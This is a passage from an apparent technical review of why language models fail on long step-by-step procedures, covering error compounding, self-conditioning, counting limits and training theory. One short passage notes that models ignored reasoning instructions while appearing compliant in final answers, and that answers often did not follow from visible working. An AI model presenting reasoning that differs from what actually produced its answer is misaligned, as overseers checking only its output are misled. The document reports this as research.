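Two studies counted missing steps separately from wrong ones, although neither taught a procedure. In one task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to list the equations that justify each step of a proof. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave an entry for only 200 of 3,904 steps, or about 5%. Only 10 models covered every step. When models gave a faulty entry, they had usually recognised that the step was valid but chosen the wrong equations. A single accuracy score would have combined these errors with the steps that GPT-4o skipped.

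In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) asked models to find their way through mazes described in text, sometimes collecting keys to open locked doors. As the routes got longer, Llama 4 Maverick's precision (the share of its actions that were correct) generally stayed high, while its recall (the share of the required actions that it included) dropped steeply. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes left out the detour to collect a key, which made the rest of its route impossible.

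When a model has been taught a procedure, the same two measures, precision and recall, would help show whether it left the procedure or made a mistake while following it. Skipping steps or stopping early would lower recall but not precision, while a wrong result at a step the model attempted would lower both.

All these counts depend on which part of the output researchers examine. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave reasoning models instructions about how to reason, such as a word limit or a particular language. Many models that appeared to follow instructions in their final responses often ignored them in their reasoning. A model could likewise solve a problem by its own method and then write out the prescribed steps in its response, and researchers who checked only the response would find no departure.

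## Why accuracy falls as the number of steps grows

A model that never skips a step will still fail more often on longer procedures, because each step is another chance to make an error. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in accuracy this explains, and about whether the chance of an error stays the same as the procedure goes on.

### A constant chance of error

If a model has the same chance p of doing each step correctly, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ.

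| Per-step accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

The last column is the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of p. When p is close to 1, this is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a one-step test, but it lets the model complete procedures about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

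The formula fits average results badly. In Panda and colleagues' arithmetic tests, average accuracy was 63% on 5-step procedures. If accuracy per step were constant, it would have to be 91.2% to give that result, and only about 0.02% of 95-step procedures would be correct, but the observed average was 20%.

That average covers 15 models and several operations, and accuracy averaged over easy and hard cases falls more slowly than a single per-step accuracy would predict. If a quarter of the problems had a per-step accuracy of 99.8% and the rest 87.4%, average accuracy would be 63% at 5 steps and 21% at 95, with nearly all the successes at 95 steps coming from the easy quarter. Shortcuts could have a similar effect, because a model can compute x + 95y directly in two calculations, however many steps the procedure has. The mismatch rules out a single per-step accuracy for all models and operations,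 but each model could still have a constant per-step accuracy on each operation. Testing that requires measuring one model's accuracy on one kind of problem at different numbers of steps.

### Noise that grows with the length of the problem

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant error rate doesn't fit such curves well either. They propose a formula in which the chance of an error depends on the length of the whole problem.

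Before a transformer writes a token, it computes a list of numbers and, in one simplified account, picks the token whose own list is closest. The account compares the transformer's list with the one an imaginary model that never makes a mistake would compute. If the difference is below a certain threshold, the right token is still the closest, but past that threshold the model writes a wrong token. An answer is therefore right only if the largest difference anywhere in it stays below the threshold.

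They trace these differences to attention. A step of long addition needs only two digits and a carry, but the model also gives a little weight to other tokens, and a longer problem contains more of them. Because these tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, their effects tend to add up instead of cancelling out. Raju and Netrapalli therefore assume that the typical size of the largest difference grows in proportion to the problem's length, c. They also assume that it follows a bell curve in each of q directions. This gives

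accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens the model might plausibly produce instead of the right one. Γ is the gamma function, defined by an integral from zero to infinity. The incomplete gamma function γ is the same integral taken only up to a finite limit, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

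The resulting curve stays close to 100% at first and then drops. The table compares it with a constant rate, using the values the researchers fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the Tower of Hanoi (r = 0.000075, q = 3). Accuracy is 50% in both columns at about 130 moves.

| Moves | Constant rate | Growing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 71% | 98% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 25% | 10% |

The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using three models that reasoned before answering (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). For several tasks, the prompt spelled out an algorithm so that a model would not fail just because it had not found one.

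In the Tower of Hanoi task, the models had to write the first c moves for ten disks. The prompt explained how to choose the disk for each move from the move's number in binary. Move 6, for example, is 110, and its last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. The prompt also gave the fixed direction in which each disk goes around the rods. These rules are much easier to follow than the recursive algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied, because the model has no unfinished calls to keep track of. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted the decline.

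The formula also fitted most of the other results. The clearest exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. They wrote a second prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair and pass on the carries. With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models.

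Supplying the procedure also seems to have helped two of the models. In the fitted curves, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falls to 50% at about 19 digits with the ordinary prompt and 36 with the procedure. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy falls to 50% at about 20 digits with the ordinary prompt and 27 with the procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with the ordinary prompt fit the formula too poorly for this comparison.

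The researchers conclude that small errors accumulate until the model writes a wrong token, and that the collapse in accuracy is not a failure of reasoning. The second claim has some support, because the models were given the algorithms and didn't need to work them out. But the researchers scored only final answers, so the results don't show whether the models followed the algorithms. Accuracy could fall in a similar way if a model became more likely to abandon an algorithm on long problems.

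A good fit is also weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The results fit about equally well whether the noise is assumed to grow with the length or with its square root. The researchers chose the length because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. Even so, the fitted q for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition with the procedure was 0.56, which can't be a number of competing tokens.

A multiplication test provides more direct support. If the model loses track of the relevant digits among similar ones, labels should help. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit's place. With this prompt, Flash did better than either Flash or Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The fitted length at which Flash had an even chance of being right rose from about 8 digits to about 17. The labels work much like the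 column letters that other researchers added to long sums. However, the new prompt also changed the procedure to polynomial multiplication, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan by telling the model what to do at every step. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32, the four totals are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

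The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and let them write only the totals. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no more knowledge or planning from them than from smaller ones.

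A separate score measured whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. This score fell as the turns went on. Unlike per-step accuracy, it includes steps that follow an error, so it can show how errors affect later steps.

Part of the fall may come from the additions getting somewhat harder. The first turn needs no real addition because the total starts at 0, and later totals tend to be larger, typically several hundred by turn 100. But the models were almost perfect when they only had to look up words or add two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the words. As with Codex's copying errors in long addition, the models had more trouble keeping the state correct while doing something else than with the basic calculation.

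### Errors in the model's own history

To find out why accuracy fell in later turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varying how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The turn number and the length of the text stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the earlier errors.

With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the longer context. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the number of errors, an effect called self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes will probably contain more of them.

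Making models larger prevented the drop in accuracy only when the history was correct. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to the history.

A wrong total may also leave the model with two reasonable ways to continue, from the total as written or from the correct one. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from this ambiguity rather than from any tendency to imitate mistakes. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that errors in the context make later steps less reliable, because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

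Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved the performance of Gemma 3 12B, as expected if old errors do harm. Older turns can be dropped in this task because the next total depends only on the last one. When models were asked to check their previous total, some Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled up the context window. Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes while checking. Worked reasoning in the chain-of-thought style did not remove the effect of old errors either.

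Earlier errors did not have the same effect on the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering, as they had been trained to do. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that the absence of their earlier reasoning from the context may have helped. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If they recalculated the total from the words instead of updating it at each step, that would explain how they avoided the errors, but their accuracy would be only weak evidence that they can keep updating it over many steps.

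Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one response. The researchers gave each model all the words at once and measured how many it could add while being right at least 80% of the time. Without written working, no model they tested could add more than six. With reasoning, the totals for four models from 2025 were 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5 added the words one at a time, with the same accuracy at each step, its result would require 99.99% accuracy per step. But the order of the words doesn't affect their sum, so it could have grouped them instead. Reasoning also made a large difference on products of small matrices, where order does matter.

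Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in records of AI agents' failures on three benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker than the results from planted errors, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't find another approach.

### One move at a time

If a model's earlier errors harm its later steps, the simplest remedy is to hide them all. Pushkin and Abbé gave the model a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then compared three ways of working that differed in how much of its earlier work it could see. In the first, the model wrote the whole solution in one response, with all its earlier moves in view. In the second, it wrote as many moves as it chose, then started afresh from the position it had reached. In the third, it made each move in a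 separate request and saw only the current position.

Isolated moves were usually the most reliable, but they have a weakness that the researchers call the no-recovery bottleneck. The model writes a move and the resulting position, and the next request starts from that position. If the model leaves out a checker, the next request doesn't include the earlier position that would reveal the mistake, so all later moves start from a wrong board.

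This matters most when the errors fall on the same few moves. A puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour takes 195 moves to solve. Suppose a model always gets 194 of them right but gets the other one wrong 60% of the time. Its average accuracy per move is 99.7%. If every move had that accuracy, the model would solve 55% of puzzles, but it solves only 40%. Voting, where the model is asked for each move many times and the most common answer is used, would reduce the solve rate to nearly zero, because the most common answer on the hard move is wrong. If the same number of errors were spread over all 195 moves, voting would remove almost all of them.

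Most errors in Checker Jumping were mistakes in writing down the new position. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, so the board became one square too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long row of blue ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini rarely recorded a position wrongly and more often chose the wrong move.

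Some context from before the difficult move could prevent the error. On one such move with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right in half of its attempts when it started at that move, in 74% when it started one move earlier, and in all of them when it started two moves earlier. So although wrong earlier steps can harm a model's accuracy, correct ones can improve it.

Their method, LEAD, uses this. A program first prompts the model several times for the next move. If all the answers agree, it accepts that move. If not, it prompts the model for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It discards sequences that contradict the moves already made and counts each remaining sequence as a vote for the move it gives at the current position, until one move leads by three votes.

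o4-mini solved 100% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour this way, 56% with 12 and 76% with 13, whereas plain isolated moves failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. Without combining sequences with different starting points, o4-mini solved no puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour. Without looking ahead beyond the current move, it solved 28% of them.

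To achieve these gains, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens for a solution with 13 checkers of each colour, compared with 460,000 for plain isolated moves. The program also stored the position and decided which answers to count, so the success rates describe the model and program together.

Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers, or the squares of the board, might prevent many of the recording errors, but they did not test this.

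### Counting items that look the same

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, studied the difficulty of identical items directly by asking models to count the letters in rows of one repeated letter, such as "a, a, a". They tested each of 205 models on longer and longer rows to find the length up to which the model gave the exact number more often than not.

The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within a stretch about a tenth as long as the model's limit. Independent errors would produce a much more gradual decline. With a constant error rate per step, accuracy would fall to 80% at about a third of the length at which it reaches 50%, and to 20% at more than twice that length. The noise formula gives a steeper drop, but with the values for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table above, it would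 still be far more gradual than the observed one.

Written reasoning did not generally help. Dai and Fan tested each of 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens.

Three models also did three tasks with a running value that they could write down and connect to a particular place in the input. They followed a chain of words, each pointing to the next; applied a list of additions and subtractions to a starting number; and tracked the state of a four-state machine, using a table of how each new word changed it. The results table shows the largest number of steps at which each model was still right more than half the time. The tests stopped at 320 steps.

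| Model | Identical items | Word chain | Running total | Four-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 299 | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 115 | at least 320 | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | at least 320 | 276 | at least 320 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra could do at least roughly three times as many steps as the number of items they could count. The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash don't show this difference, because it failed on the running total before it reached its counting limit, and the other tests stopped too soon to show whether it could go further.

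Dai and Fan argue that the difference is whether a model can connect a written value to its place in the input. In a list of additions, a model can write "after adding 17, the total is 240" and then find the line after 17. In a row of identical letters, it can write "40 so far", but nothing in the row marks the fortieth letter.

Without such a mark, the models sometimes stopped counting in the wrong place. The researchers examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count. In 125 of them, the model wrote out its own list and stopped at a round number, and in 96 it continued past the true end. In one trace, the model continued to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual letters. In 434 of the 697 traces, the final answer didn't follow from the visible working.

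A trace can support a procedure much better if it records both the current state and where the next step should begin. Many scratchpads record only the state. In the parity task, the running answer doesn't show which digits of a list such as 1 1 1 1 1 1 the model has already used. The algorithmic prompt for parity dealt with this by rewriting the list without the used digit.

Rewriting also becomes unreliable when the row is long. When Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy a row of identical items, Gemini 3.7 Flash began to fail after 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 after 448. Gemini left out blocks of 50 to 200 items, while Claude added extra ones. Labeling each item should be safer, because the model can name the item it has just used in its trace, and a missing label is easier to detect. The polynomial prompt for multiplication is some evidence that this works.

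Identical items are probably only part of the difficulty, however. In a separate experiment, six open-weight models had to count one kind of item among others and answer immediately. They did badly even at counts well below their limits for identical items. The counting prompts also taught no procedure, so the results show which tasks are hard for a model using its own method, but not how far it could get with well-labelled steps.

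### Where the first error should fall

If one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, the first error is enough to cause failure. The explanations differ in where they predict that error will occur and what kind of error it will be.

| Explanation | Where the first error comes | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | Equally likely at each step the model reaches, whatever the total length | Slips |
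| Noise that grows with length | Where the context is long, which may be at the start if the input is long | Mostly slips, though a wrong token can also end the trace |
| Self-conditioning | No prediction, because the effect needs an earlier error | More slips after the first |
| A few difficult steps | At the same steps in repeated attempts | Slips or wrong choices at those steps |
| No way to mark a place | Near a length that depends on the model | Miscounting, stopping early or running on |

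Early errors are consistent with a constant error rate. With 99% accuracy per step, half of attempts would go wrong within the first 69 steps, even if the procedure had a thousand. But a constant rate would not make the same opening steps less reliable on longer problems, as Anil and colleagues found for parity. Noise that grows with the length of the context would explain their result, because the whole string is in the context from the beginning. Codex also made most of its first copying errors early in a sum, when its lines were longest.

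Claude 3.7 Sonnet's early errors with twelve disks are harder to explain this way. The prompt for twelve disks is hardly longer than the one for ten, and the opening moves are the same. The model's hidden reasoning may have been longer, or the model may have approached the larger puzzle differently.

Self-conditioning can't explain a first error, because the context contains no mistakes before it. It can therefore explain only a small part of the collapse in strictly scored puzzles, mainly through mistakes in the reasoning before the final list of moves. It matters more when a model can make errors and still recover, such as in long tasks that let it check its work.

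These explanations account for slips better than for departures from the procedure. Some departures may begin as slips in choosing the next step, since a wrong token could make a model leave a loop too soon. But a copying error doesn't explain why a model writes that it will cut a list short. Arithmetic noise also doesn't explain why the models in the mobile-network tests stopped calling tools and wrote their summaries early, because those tests didn't require them to keep totals.

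To separate several of these causes, researchers could give a model a correct trace of a taught procedure up to step 20, ask for step 21, and repeat this with problems of different total lengths. Accuracy should stay the same if the error rate is constant, but fall on longer inputs if noise grows. Changing the starting point would show which steps are difficult, and planting errors in the first 20 steps would measure self-conditioning. Researchers could also let the model continue to the end and count how often it left the procedure without first making a slip.

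## What theory says about learning a procedure from short examples

A model can fail on long problems for several reasons that are hard to separate in experiments. Its network may be unable to carry out the procedure, training on short traces may have taught it a different rule, or a rule that looks right for a few steps may go wrong when the model applies it hundreds of times. Mathematical analysis can study each reason separately, but only for models much simpler than a large language model.

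### What a transformer can represent

Hou and colleagues tested Turing Programs in experiments and also proved that a transformer can in principle carry out most of them. They wrote the proof as a program in RASP, a programming language whose commands correspond to operations a transformer can perform.

The program extends the method such transformers use to copy text, which is to look up the last few tokens they wrote. In the Turing version, the transformer first works out what each cell of the previous tape will contain after the next step. It needs only the neighbouring cells for this, because a Turing machine changes the tape only near its head. The transformer then copies from the updated tape.

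Suppose the tape is 7 3 [5] 9 2, where the brackets mark the head, and the machine has to replace 5 with 8 and move right. The updated tape is 7 3 8 [9] 2. After writing 7 3, the transformer finds 7 3 in the updated tape and writes the 8 that follows. It then looks for 3 8, which occurs only in the updated tape, and writes [9].

Like ordinary copying, this method can fail if the same run of n tokens occurs twice. The theorem therefore covers only inputs without such repeats and machines that never produce them. The machine's head must also stay within the space the input occupies. Under these conditions, a program whose length is proportional to n simulates the machine correctly for exp(n) steps. Taken literally, that is about 22,000 steps for n = 10 and 485 million for n = 20. Long repeats are rare in random text but common in real problems. The rows of identical letters that models had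 trouble counting would break the condition.

Hou and colleagues wrote the program by hand, so the proof shows that a suitable program exists, but not that training would find it. A transformer may also be able to represent rules that work only up to the training length, such as finding a digit by its distance. In their addition experiments, results on longer sums varied between training runs.

Hou and colleagues tried to choose a program that might extend to longer inputs after training. It does no arithmetic with positions, because earlier researchers had suggested that programs relying on such arithmetic may not generalise to longer inputs. That suggestion is a hypothesis about training, which the proof doesn't establish.

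### When training finds the rule

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved a result about training itself. Each problem in their tasks is a chain of short statements. For a twelve-hour clock, it might look like this:

```
b = a + 5
c = b + 2
d = c + 9
a = 3
```

The model has to write b = 8, c = 10 and d = 7. To get c, it must find the latest value, b = 8, and the statement c = b + 2, which uses b. The model has no positional encoding, but it can find both by the name b, wherever they are in the text.

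The researchers first train the part of the network that does the calculation, using one-step problems because these contain nothing irrelevant. They then keep that part fixed and train the attention on two-step problems, where it has to learn which statements to use.

After this training, the network is almost always right at each step on problems of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1 whose value the theorem doesn't give. If c were ½, the limit for a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would be around 100 steps.

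The limit comes from attention to irrelevant statements. Suppose that after training, a share ε of the attention on a two-step problem goes to the wrong statements. Leaving out constants, the share on a problem with L steps is at most about

L / (L + 1/ε)

If ε is 0.001, this gives 1% for 10 steps, 9% for 100 and 50% for 1,000. The network can tolerate some misplaced attention, but with enough steps the relevant statements no longer dominate. Raju and Netrapalli proposed a similar cause for the errors large models make on long problems.

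The guarantee is weaker for tasks like tracking a ball under one of five cups, where each statement rearranges the cups. On the clock, only one of the twelve possible turns takes the hand from 3 to 8, but 24 of the 120 ways to rearrange five cups take a ball from the second place to the fourth. A network that uses the wrong statement therefore still has a one in five chance of getting the right answer. This means training does less to correct misplaced attention, and Huang and colleagues guarantee success only up to twice the training length.

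To learn longer problems, the network solves problems twice as long as those it was trained on, then trains on its own answers. Nine such doublings would take it from problems of 2 steps to problems of 1,024. In the theory, this can continue until a problem uses all the available names, because the network's answers are almost certain to be right at each new length. In practice, any wrong answers would also become training data.

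If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the cup task at every length without writing intermediate steps. Huang and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that ordinary training can teach a transformer such a task.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained a small network on five-step problems and had it write its own traces during the test. On a clock with six positions, it was nearly perfect even at 160 steps. On rearrangements of five items, accuracy fell much sooner. After further training on its own answers to problems of 10, 20 and 40 steps, the network did about as well on rearrangements as on the clock.

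The theorem guarantees accuracy at each step when all the earlier steps are correct. If the remaining error rate is small enough for the number of steps, whole traces will usually be correct. The theorem does not cover what happens after a mistake. It also does not cover stopping early, because the network has no end marker to write.

Its other assumptions are also far from a large language model. The network has only one layer. Its attention weights all start at zero, and the researchers keep most of them there throughout, while its other weights start at random values. Each statement reaches the network as a single unit with separate slots for its parts, so the network doesn't have to work out where a statement begins. The proof also takes the vocabulary size to infinity. A language model has many layers, usually has positional encodings, and has already learned from other text, so we can't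 use the theorem to predict how long a problem it could solve. The theorem does suggest why labels might help, since the network can find everything in these tasks by name.

### When repeated steps stay stable

A model that imitates short traces perfectly may still go wrong when it continues beyond them. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) studied this in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, using gradient descent for linear regression, a procedure that works on continuous numbers.

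A task consists of L examples, each with D input numbers and one output, and the aim is to find the D coefficients that connect the inputs to the output. Gradient descent starts with all the coefficients at zero. At each step, it compares the outputs they predict with the real ones and changes the coefficients slightly to reduce the difference:

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − (η/L) X(Xᵀsₖ − y)

Here s is the current estimate of the coefficients, X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs, and η is the step size.

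The researchers train a model on K steps of this procedure for each of M tasks. The model receives the examples and the current estimate, and has to produce the next estimate. In the test, it continues from its own estimates for more than K steps. The model is a single layer of *linear attention*, a simplified form of attention that is easier to analyse. The researchers also fix most of its weights, which leaves one D × D matrix, A, to learn:

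sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + (1/L) X(XᵀAsₖ + ηy)

The matrix determines how the model uses its current estimate. If A is −η times the identity matrix, the formula is exactly gradient descent.

Two quantities determine what happens in long runs. One is the context length per dimension, α = L/D, which is the number of examples in a task divided by the number of coefficients. The other is the training budget, φ = τ(K − 1), where τ = M/D is the number of training tasks per dimension. The formula excludes the first of the K steps because that step multiplies A by an initial estimate of zero, and so provides no information about A.

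Counting unknowns shows how large the budget has to be. The matrix has D² unknown entries. If α is above 1, each of the M(K − 1) useful steps provides D equations, so the model needs M(K − 1)D > D², which means φ > 1. If α is below 1, the examples of one task cover L of the D directions, so each step provides only L equations and the model needs φ > 1/α.

Below these thresholds, the model still fits its training traces perfectly but has not learned gradient descent. The table shows what happens when the model continues for many steps, assuming a small η. The boundaries φ₋ and φ₊ depend on α.

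| Behaviour in long runs | α above 1 | α below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery: same results as gradient descent | φ > 1 | φ > 1/α |
| Bounded error: wrong, but the error stops growing | Does not occur | φ₊ < φ < 1/α |
| Exponential divergence | Does not occur | φ₋ < φ < φ₊ |
| Quadratic divergence | φ < 1 | φ < φ₋ |

In the exact-recovery regime, training on traces of only K steps is enough to learn a rule that works for any number of steps. The number of tasks and the length of the traces matter only through φ, so longer traces can make up for fewer tasks. Longer traces help because each additional step in the model gives an estimate that differs from the earlier ones in a new direction. Steps that repeated similar states would add little.

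### Error accumulation and error amplification

To explain the two kinds of divergence, Takanami and Pehlevan follow the estimate in a single direction. Its value z changes according to

zₜ₊₁ = rzₜ + ηc

where r is the factor by which the model multiplies the old value, and ηc is the amount it adds from the examples at every step. The following table starts from zero, with ηc = 0.1.

| Steps | r = 0.9 (stable) | r = 1 (accumulation) | r = 1.1 (amplification) |
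|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.00 | about 13,780 |

Correct gradient descent behaves like the column for 0.9. As the estimate approaches the right value, the reduction from r balances the amount added, and z settles at 1. In *error accumulation*, r is 1, so the model adds the same amount at every step without correcting for what it has already added. The error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the squared error grows quadratically. In *error amplification*, the absolute value of r is greater than 1, so each step enlarges the error and it grows exponentially.

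The three columns are almost the same after two steps, so a test on traces that short would barely distinguish a rule that stays stable from one that will be wildly wrong after a hundred steps.

If the examples add nothing in the unstable directions, c is zero and neither effect occurs. Takanami and Pehlevan attribute the bounded regime to this case, which is possible when α is below 1 because a few examples provide information in only some directions.

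In both effects, the model applies the same faulty rule at every step, without randomness, whereas the formula pⁿ has a constant chance of a slip at each step. In amplification, as in self-conditioning, existing errors make later steps worse, but the cause is the learned rule rather than a tendency to imitate mistakes.

### Why more worked steps can first do harm

When α is below 1, adding worked steps can move a model from quadratic to exponential divergence. Take tasks with 96 coefficients and 60 examples, so that α is 0.625. The researchers' equation then puts φ₋ at about 0.57, and exact recovery requires φ above 1.6. With 29 training tasks, the theory gives the following results:

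| Worked steps per task (K) | Budget (φ) | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | Quadratic divergence |
| 3 | 0.60 | Exponential divergence |
| 7 | 1.81 | Exact recovery |

The boundaries are exact only as the number of coefficients goes to infinity, so for 96 coefficients this is an approximation.

With very few worked steps, the model learns little about how to use its current estimate and adds almost the same information each time. With more steps, it begins to use the estimate, but a task's 60 examples constrain each update in only 60 of 96 directions. An update can be wrong in the other 36 and still match the training trace. A new task has different examples, so the wrong part of the rule can push the model's estimate away from the answer. Once the traces come from enough tasks to cover all 96 directions, only the correct rule fits them.

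When α is above 1, every useful step tests the update in all directions. The model then learns to use its estimate correctly in some directions, and more training extends this to others. The model can still accumulate errors in directions it hasn't learned, but it doesn't amplify them.

This is a mathematical case of the problem with Anil and colleagues' parity traces, where different rules gave the same next token on every training example. In Takanami and Pehlevan's sorting example, a learner can't tell whether to keep or remove duplicates if none of the example lists contains a repeated number.

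The researchers also trained all the weights of a linear-attention model and of a model with two ordinary attention heads, to check that the pattern did not depend on fixing most of the weights. They used 32 coefficients, 24 examples per task and two worked steps. As the number of tasks grew, long runs in both models first became much worse and then suddenly became stable. With ordinary attention, the two kinds of divergence were no longer clearly separate, because r can change from step to step.

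Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that this might explain why Ren and colleagues (2026) saw a language model's performance fall and then recover during fine-tuning on long traces. The connection is speculative because Ren and colleagues observed a change during training, whereas the theory compares fully trained models that learned from different amounts of data.

The model resembles a large language model even less than Huang and colleagues' network does. It passes on a list of exact numbers instead of producing tokens, so a small error can grow gradually, whereas in a language model the error disappears if the output is still the right token. The theory's model also receives only its current estimate, so it never has to find it in a long trace. Some of the results for short contexts rest on an approximation from statistical physics instead of a complete proof. The theory makes it plausible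 that more worked steps could harm a language model at first, but developers can't use its values of φ to decide how many traces they need.

### Prompts that supply a plan

The theories so far concern training, but people can also supply a procedure in the prompt. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) treats learning from the prompt, or in-context learning, as identifying a task. An ideal predictor uses the examples in the prompt to infer which task from its original training applies. If a task was not in that training, no number of examples will let the predictor identify it.

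A plan can avoid this obstacle by dividing the new task into K steps that the model has met before. At each step, the model receives an instruction, N worked examples of that step, and the current state. The researchers then bound the total error by adding up the errors of the steps:

total error ≤ Σₖ (βₖe^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

The first term is the chance of misidentifying the step, which shrinks exponentially as the prompt includes more examples. It depends on how hard the step is to identify (βₖ) and how much each example helps (αₖ, which is unrelated to the α above). If βₖ is 1 and αₖ is 0.5, the chance is 0.7% with ten examples and 0.005% with twenty. The second term, εₖ, is the difference between the real model and the ideal predictor. Adding examples does not necessarily reduce it.

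If εₖ is 1% at every step, the bound is at least 10% for ten steps and at least 100% for a hundred, where it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total below 5%, the average error per step must be below 0.5% for ten steps and below 0.005% for a thousand. Any fixed error per step, however small, therefore makes the bound useless once the plan is long enough. With the values above, doubling the plan's length requires only one or two more examples per step to keep the total identification error the same, but the model's own error per step has to halve to keep its total the same.

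This is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a long plan will fail. Some errors might cancel out, or a later step might correct them. But if any error ruins the answer, and each step independently has the same probability p of being correct, the probability that a plan of n steps succeeds is pⁿ, which falls as n grows.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang illustrate why familiar steps matter, using Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on six-digit addition and tested it on seven-digit addition. One plan used six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by ten, and the model received 10,000 additional training examples for each of these operations. Another plan included seven-digit addition as a step, with no additional training on it, and the model did worse with this plan than when it answered directly. A poor plan can therefore be worse than none,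 but the difference in training makes the two plans hard to compare. The experiment also didn't vary the number of steps, so it doesn't test how errors add up.

The theory takes the plan as given. In its main version, a separate program extracts the state after each step and gives the model a new prompt, so the model can't skip a step or stop early. The theory therefore leaves out most departures from the procedure. Its bound also assumes that each step starts from a correct state. For a real language model, nobody can observe exactly which tasks its original training covered, and the paper doesn't estimate the error terms for long plans. The bound shows how errors can add up, but not how many steps a particular model can complete.
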